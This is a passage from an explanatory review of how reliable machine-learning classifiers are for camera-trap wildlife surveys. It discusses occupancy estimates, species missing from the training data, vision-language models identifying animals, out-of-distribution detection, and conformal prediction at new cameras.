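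In Nepal, the classifiers gave unreliable results for two rare species. No version recovered the response of nilgai, a large antelope with 185 training images. According to the expert labels, sambar deer, with 265 training images, were more common inside the national park than outside. The main classifier missed this difference, but some of the degraded ones appeared to detect it. Bevan and colleagues concluded that this match was accidental, because the degraded classifiers were labelling other species as sambar.

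A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its occupancy results were right. When the researchers added wrong training labels, classification got worse, but the error in the occupancy results didn't rise with it. Activity patterns followed accuracy more closely, probably because they depend on many detections spread across day and night, so losing the night-time ones changes the curve. Projects can check a particular conclusion better by repeating the analysis on an expert-labelled sample than by relying on an accuracy score.

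### Correcting the estimates with confidence scores and human labels

Ecologists can correct an occupancy estimate by adding the rate of false detections, f, to the model. Santoro and colleagues warn that the parameters of such models are often hard to estimate. Suppose a species uses 30% of sites, with a detection probability, p, of 0.6 at those sites and f = 0.1 elsewhere. A species that uses 70% of sites, with p = 0.1 and f = 0.6, would produce the same pattern of detections. Ecologists can rule out the second explanation by assuming that real detections are more frequent than false ones, but that may not be true for a rare species. Human labels help because they show which detections are real.

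Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, combine the two kinds of label in one statistical model. They studied the body condition of white-tailed deer in North Carolina, which experts score from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump), and not species identity. For each deer, the model treats the true score y as unknown and weighs three sources of evidence:

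P(y | everything) ∝ P(y | habitat) × P(classifier's confidences | y) × P(human label | y)

Suppose a deer's true score is either 3 or 4. In that habitat 3s are three times as common, so the odds of a 4 start at 1 to 3. The classifier gives 0.3 to a 3 and 0.7 to a 4. This output is four times as likely for a real 4 as for a real 3, so it raises the odds to 4 to 3, or a probability of 0.57. If a person also scores the deer as a 4, and people do that 19 times as often for a real 4 as for a real 3, the probability rises to 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 would have excluded the classifier's output, because its higher value was only 0.7.

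The model estimates these likelihoods and the habitat effects together, so its conclusions reflect uncertainty about a deer's score. The researchers tested it on 100 simulated datasets. The table gives the results for one habitat effect whose true size was 0.2.

| Data used | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top labels, threshold 0.9 | 6.86 | 81% |
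| Human labels for 10% of images | 10.32 | 93% |
| All classifier confidences | 2.55 | 97% |
| All confidences and the human labels | 2.49 | 97% |

Most of the gain came from keeping all the confidence scores instead of discarding the low ones, and the human labels added little. But the simulated classifier matched the statistical model's assumptions, giving 60% confidence to the true score on average at every site. Real classifiers can behave differently at new sites, where human labels would probably matter more.

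On the real deer images, a simpler analysis with a threshold of 0.9 discarded 30% of the image sequences. The combined model detected that deer are in better condition in green, open habitat, but the simpler analysis didn't. Ecologists expect that effect because such habitat offers more food that deer can reach.

Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier model that combines confidence scores and human labels to estimate occupancy, and *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) adds a way to choose what people should review. These methods correct errors among categories the analysis already includes. In the deer study, for example, every animal had a true score between 1 and 5. An unseen species has no category, so the model would divide its probability among the wrong categories.

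### The species these comparisons leave out

Estimating occupancy or activity takes a reasonable number of detections, so nearly every comparison removed the species with the fewest images before it began.

| Study | What it compared | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Whytock and colleagues | Occupancy and activity of 4 species | Gorillas, which had more than five captures at only 7 of 227 cameras |
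| Thornton's team | Occupancy of a small subset of species | Mammals under 1 kg, according to AcademicJobs |
| Santoro and colleagues | Occupancy of 5 species or families | Every class with fewer than 100 images |
| Bevan and colleagues | All three measures for 20 of 47 groups in Kenya and 8 of 29 in Nepal | Groups with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test data, birds, livestock and mixed groups of similar species |

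The comparison in Malawi kept all 37 of its classes when it counted richness, but it too covered only animals on the classifier's list.

These filters remove some of the animals that matter most to conservation. The endangered Iberian lynx lives in Doñana but is not among the five kinds of animal in the Spanish comparison. Leaving out its images also leaves out any classifier mistakes on them, such as labelling a lynx as a fox, so the occupancy estimates for the remaining species may look more accurate than they would in practice.

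Bevan and colleagues made the task easier in other ways. They allowed their classifiers to answer only with the species in the analysis, so estimated species richness in Nepal could never exceed eight. The test images came from the same cameras as the training images but were taken later. They also excluded a species from the activity comparison when a degraded classifier produced fewer than 20 detections of it, so the average covered only the species that the classifier still detected often enough.

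The studies are good evidence for using machine labels to study common animals that the classifier was trained to recognize. They don't show that machine labels can reveal a new species, and Whytock and colleagues state that a trained model cannot detect one.

A species missing from the training data can also distort the results for a species that was included. Suppose badgers use 40 of 100 sites, wild boar spread to 30 of them over five years, and the classifier labels every boar as a badger. If the boar settle independently of where badgers live, about 18 of their sites have no badgers. Badger occupancy then appears to rise from 40% to 58%, and a project might report that badgers are recovering. Species richness at those 18 sites would still correctly rise by one, because a new species has arrived at each, even though it is recorded under the wrong name.

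Only a comparison with expert labels that included the boar would expose the mistake. The test data might contain ten boar pictures in the first year, and the minimum counts used in the studies in Kenya, Nepal and Spain would have excluded them.

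## Whether the same failures appear in other AI systems

A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has no fixed label list, so it can name a wild boar that a local classifier has no label for. It can also reply that it can't identify an animal. If it did both reliably, it would avoid the camera-trap classifier's main problem with unseen species.

### General-purpose models asked to name animals

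In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that live in Colombia. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where people post pictures of wild organisms and help each other identify them. Paez Salamanca told the model in the prompt that the animal had been seen in Colombia, although some of the pictures came from other countries. The model had to give a family, genus and species for every picture, with a confidence label of high, medium or low.

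GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 9.5% of the pictures. The table also gives the study's predicted accuracy for species with few photographs on iNaturalist. Paez Salamanca fitted curves relating accuracy to the number of photographs, and took the predictions from the curves at the 10th percentile, the number of photographs that 90% of a group's species exceed.

| Group | Correct species, all pictures | Predicted accuracy at the 10th percentile |
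|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Birds | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| Fishes | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Mammals | 17.2% | 41.0% |
| Reptiles | 18.9% | 10.8% |

The predictions are hard to reconcile with the raw counts. Accuracy rose with the number of photographs, so little-photographed mammals should score below the mammal average, but their predicted score is 41%. In the curves, medium-confidence answers count for half and low-confidence answers for a quarter. This weighting can't explain the difference, because the weighted mammal average would be under 23% even if every high-confidence answer was right. The predictions for amphibians, birds and fishes have the same problem. The predictions may describe well-photographed species instead, and the raw counts are safer to use.

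The model's stated confidence was little help in finding the correct answers. It rated its confidence as high for 154 answers, medium for 8,357 and low for 1,489. The study doesn't give the accuracy for each rating, but only 948 answers were correct, so at most 11% of the medium-confidence answers can have been right. A project that accepted high and medium answers and reviewed the rest would have accepted at least 7,563 wrong names. However, the prompt told the model to choose low or medium when it was unsure, so a medium rating could also indicate uncertainty.

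The prompt also told GPT-5.2 to guess and not to leave any field blank, so the study measures how well the model identifies animals when it must answer. It can't show whether the model would have declined if allowed.

Its clearest finding is that accuracy depends on how well documented a species is. For mammals, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of photographs tripled the odds of a correct answer. Claude and Gemini models showed similar patterns. *FishNet++* (2025) found a steeper drop for fish, where GPT-4o identified 17.9% of frequent species and 1.2% of rare ones. A model without a label list may still have effectively never learned some species, and nobody can look up which ones.

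Camera-trap images make species identification harder. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models small enough to run on a computer beside the camera. The best of them, choosing from 96 species, correctly identified 56.5% of clean iNaturalist photographs and 34.2% of camera-trap images, a drop of 22.3 percentage points. BioCLIP, the specialist model, was far more accurate on both, but it still dropped 18 points, from 89.0% to 71.0%.

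When the researchers removed the list of 96 names, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the general-purpose models' answers were species that don't exist. A closed-set classifier can't make this mistake. Software can easily catch invented names by checking them against a taxonomic database, but this won't detect a real species name given to the wrong animal.

### When models may answer "Unknown"

*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 general-purpose models to identify the order, family, genus and species of insects in pictures, answering "Unknown" wherever they were uncertain. The test used 200 pictures of 100 known species from iNaturalist and 237 pictures of 100 "novel" ones, mostly from light traps in Central and South America. "Novel" means only that the models had almost certainly trained on few or no labelled pictures of these insects, though some may also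 be new to science.

The models flagged between 55% and 88% of the novel pictures. That range includes the Gorongosa system's 75.7% on new categories, but the models also left many known species unnamed.

| Model | Known pictures given no species name | Novel pictures correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 58.7% |
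| o3 | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus and two other models tied for the highest flagging rate, 87.76%. Claude 3 Opus never named a known species, and the other two named 5% or fewer of them. A model that answered "Unknown" every time would probably get the same flagging rate. The rate may be below 100% because 12 of the novel species did have species labels.

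GPT-4.1 separated the two groups best, flagging pictures of novel species at a rate 16 percentage points higher than pictures of known ones. In a collection with 980 pictures of known species and 20 of novel ones, it would flag about 382 known and 11 novel, so one flagged picture in 36 would show a novel species. Flagging pictures at random would give one in 50.

Answering "unknown" for a known species was often sensible, because the models could identify hardly any of them. The highest species-level F1 score was 3%. "Unknown" therefore seems to have meant that the model couldn't identify the species, which was also the case for most known insects. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be able to identify more insects.

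Some photographs don't contain enough information for anyone to name the species. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,253 bird photographs that iNaturalist users could identify only to genus, for example because the species differ mainly in song. It compared these with 31,885 photographs that people could identify to species. A good system would give only the genus for the first group and name the species for the second.

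Lawrence and colleagues measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the two groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. The best score was 53.2. GPT-5 correctly named 10.4% of the identifiable birds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named 12.7%. Giving the models a list of species known to live at each location greatly improved identification, but it barely changed the average separation score and lowered the score for the general-purpose models.

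The wording of the request also affected how often a model refused. Across 15 phrasings with the same meaning, one open model's refusal rate typically ranged from 3% to 23%. Telling another model to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%. A project that relied on such refusals would need to test its exact prompt on its own pictures, and again after changing the prompt or the model.

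### New categories or new appearances

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful for finding new species only if it flags an animal missing from the training data, such as a boar, and accepts a known animal in new conditions, such as a deer photographed in infrared. Results from other kinds of images suggest that many detectors do this poorly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) used hand-picked unknown categories that differed from the known ones in content but as little as possible in appearance. Many modern detectors responded more to changes in appearance than to new categories, and much of their advantage over older methods disappeared.

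In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. They first split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 500 known and 500 unknown, with close relatives on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians were known and Great Pyrenees were unknown. They then added pictures from the same categories that differed in style and image quality.

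All nine methods tested lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points of AUROC in the second step, when the appearance of the images also changed. The resemblance between known and unknown categories seems to have mattered more. One method, NegLabel, scored 94.8 on a standard benchmark with very different unknowns, 72.2 when the unknowns were close relatives of the known categories, and 68.5 once the appearance changed too.

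*OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that a change in appearance often led detectors to reject known categories in satellite images as unknown. The African benchmarks could not measure this error because they did not test known animals at new cameras.

Whether flagging an altered image counts as an error depends on what the detector is for. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says detectors should flag altered images, since a network may be unreliable on them. *COOkeD* says detectors should accept them. A single score can't serve both purposes, because an infrared image of a deer would have to be flagged for one and accepted for the other.

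Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas won't solve the problem. To find out how well any formula could do, they trained a simple classifier on labelled features from both known and unknown images, an advantage real detectors never have. It still could not fully separate the two groups on difficult tests, and more than 5% error remained with the largest vision model they tried. The features therefore lacked some of the information needed to recognise the unknown images.

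The rest of the information is hard to find without examples of the unknown images. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one set of unknown images, a standard distance method improved by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Another approach is to train a model to learn how common each kind of input is among the known data, and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show why this can fail even if the model is perfect. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for known animals and on 2 for unknown ones. Values of −2 and 2 are equally rare among known animals, so the model can't distinguish them by rarity and flags both. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from an unknown animal as from a known one, whereas a value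 of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from a known one.

They found similar failures in a language model that judges whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted more than 92% of pairs from each of two other collections. But one of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels, so accepting its pairs may be correct, as with the infrared deer. This makes the result weaker evidence of failure than it first appears.

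The argument applies most directly to a classifier that has learned only the categories on its label list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that broad pretraining usually helps. Detectors built on BioCLIP 2 did reject many African animals outside their label lists, but this doesn't refute the argument, because BioCLIP 2 had probably trained on those animals.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. They added noise, blur and similar damage to both known and unknown pictures. Detectors that relied on stored statistics from the training images fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The two groups were still easy to separate, given the right direction in feature space.

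Their method, DART, estimates that direction from unlabelled pictures as they arrive. It keeps one running average of the features of pictures that seem known and another for pictures that seem unknown. It scores each new picture by its distance from the two averages:

S = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_unknown)

DART gives a picture 0.3 from the known average and 0.9 from the unknown average a score of 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75. If fog changes every picture, both averages shift too, so comparing the two distances remains useful. On damaged ImageNet pictures, DART's AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of earlier methods.

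In DART's main tests, half of the pictures in every batch were unknown. A camera that takes 20 pictures of boar in a season of 10,000 would provide very few for building the "unknown" average. DART also makes its first guesses using softmax scores, so blurred deer could end up in the "unknown" average and confidently misnamed boar in the known one.

### Conformal prediction at new cameras

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It gives each image a set of possible labels and promises that the sets will contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To set it up, one needs labelled calibration images that the classifier hasn't trained on. Each gets a score:

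s = 1 − p(correct label)

With 99 calibration images, the cutoff, q, is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every label y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q. If q is 0.85, the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with probabilities of 0.70 for deer, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for badger would get the set {deer, fox}.

The guarantee holds when the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the set includes the correct label. At a new camera, poorer pictures may lower the correct label's probability, so it misses the cutoff more often.

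*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* tested this on iWildCam with a target of 90%. Without correction, the sets contained the right label only 79.6% of the time. The proposed correction uses unlabelled images from the new setting, 300 in the main experiments. The classifier scores every label on its list for each image, so the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The method uses these limits to calculate how far the hit rate could be from its target, then reweights the calibration images to reduce that possible gap. If the new images look harder, difficult calibration images get more weight, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger.

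A second version replaces the lowest and highest scores with narrower estimates. One is the score of a label drawn at random according to the classifier's own probabilities, and the other is the score of a label drawn from the whole list with every label equally likely. The correct score may fall outside this range, but this version worked better.

| Method | Sets containing the correct label | Average labels per set |
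|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 24.4 |
| Reweighting, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 37.5 |
| Reweighting, narrower estimates | 88.2% | 46.2 |
| Larger sets when probabilities are spread out | 95.2% | 79.7 |
| Ideal correction | 90.0% | 51.6 |

The repair recovered most of the missing hit rate but made the lists much longer. A reviewer learns little from a list of 46 of iWildCam's 182 labels. Even the ideal correction needed about 52 labels, so the classifier's weakness at these cameras limits any method of this kind.

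The same thing happened with more severely altered everyday pictures. On the most heavily damaged ImageNet images, the uncorrected sets contained the correct label 29.8% of the time. The better version of the correction raised this to 84.0%, with an average of 266 labels per set. Reweighting can worsen this rate when the setting has hardly changed, so the researchers advise checking for a change first.

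None of this protects against unseen species. The boar that scored 0.94 as a badger would get the set {badger}, which looks like a certain identification. The repair can't add "boar" to the set, because it also assumes that the correct label is on the list. If 2% of the pictures showed boar and the hit rate stayed at 90% for all the others, the overall rate would fall only to 88.2%, which would barely reveal the problem.

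### Whether the best method stays the best

The best rejection method differed between the African and Swedish camera-trap models, and it also varies across other collections. Noda and colleagues ran the same nine methods on images similar to ImageNet's and on iWildCam, with about half of iWildCam's labels treated as unknown. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of unknown categories from a few example images, ranked first on the ImageNet-like images, with an AUROC of 81.0, but last on iWildCam, with 57.6. NegLabel, which compares each picture with extra labels from outside the known list, ranked eighth on the ImageNet-like images and first on iWildCam, with 78.7.

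The order hardly changed when the pictures looked different but the categories stayed the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The type of unknown seems to matter more, as Lang also found.

The iWildCam scores may be a poor measure of how well these methods detect unseen animals, though. Noda and colleagues counted "empty" as one of the unknown categories, so a method could score well partly by recognising images with no animal. CLIP without extra training named only 8% to 15% of the known animals correctly, yet one of the simplest methods built on it had an AUROC of 76.4. A model that recognises so few animals seems unlikely to be that good at spotting new ones.

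Methods for detecting unfamiliar images are similarly inconsistent in medical imaging. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, one method has an average FPR95 of 66.9% on one group of tests and 23.2% on another. A second method averages 65.0% and 40.9%. A hospital that chose between them using only the first group of tests could therefore pick the second method, which accepts far more unfamiliar images on the other group.

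### What makes wildlife different

Biologists agree on how species are grouped, so a wildlife classifier's answer can be useful even when it is only partly correct. For example, "cat family" is a useful label for a cat species missing from the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the species right for 12.7% of the identifiable birds in *RealBirdID* but the genus right for 52.8%. By contrast, a medical scan with an unfamiliar artefact, or an unusual request to a chatbot, may not belong to any agreed broader group.

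Taxonomy and range maps also help ecologists guess which unfamiliar species will turn up. A project in a country without boar can collect boar pictures from a neighbouring country before any boar arrive. Li and colleagues found that this kind of preparation depends on how closely the collected examples resemble the unknowns that appear later. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. They point out that in driving, each unfamiliar object may be different from the last, so representative examples are much harder to collect.

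Animals often pass a camera more than once, so a system that misses some encounters can still discover that a species has arrived, as at Gorongosa. A self-driving car may have only one chance to judge an obstacle correctly.

Experts can also return to a camera-trap picture months later, compare it with others and correct the record. These checks also let researchers measure errors, since calculating a flagging rate requires knowing what was in the pictures. However, specialists could identify many of the insects in *TerraIncognita* only to order or family, and many wildlife pictures are too poor for anyone to identify the animal.

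Finally, wild animals don't try to fool the classifier. Deliberately altered inputs are among the hardest for detectors applied to an already trained classifier, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A boar looks the same after a project starts flagging boar, but a person trying to get a banned picture past a filter can keep changing the picture until it gets through. A detection rate measured on boar would probably overstate how often the filter stops that person.
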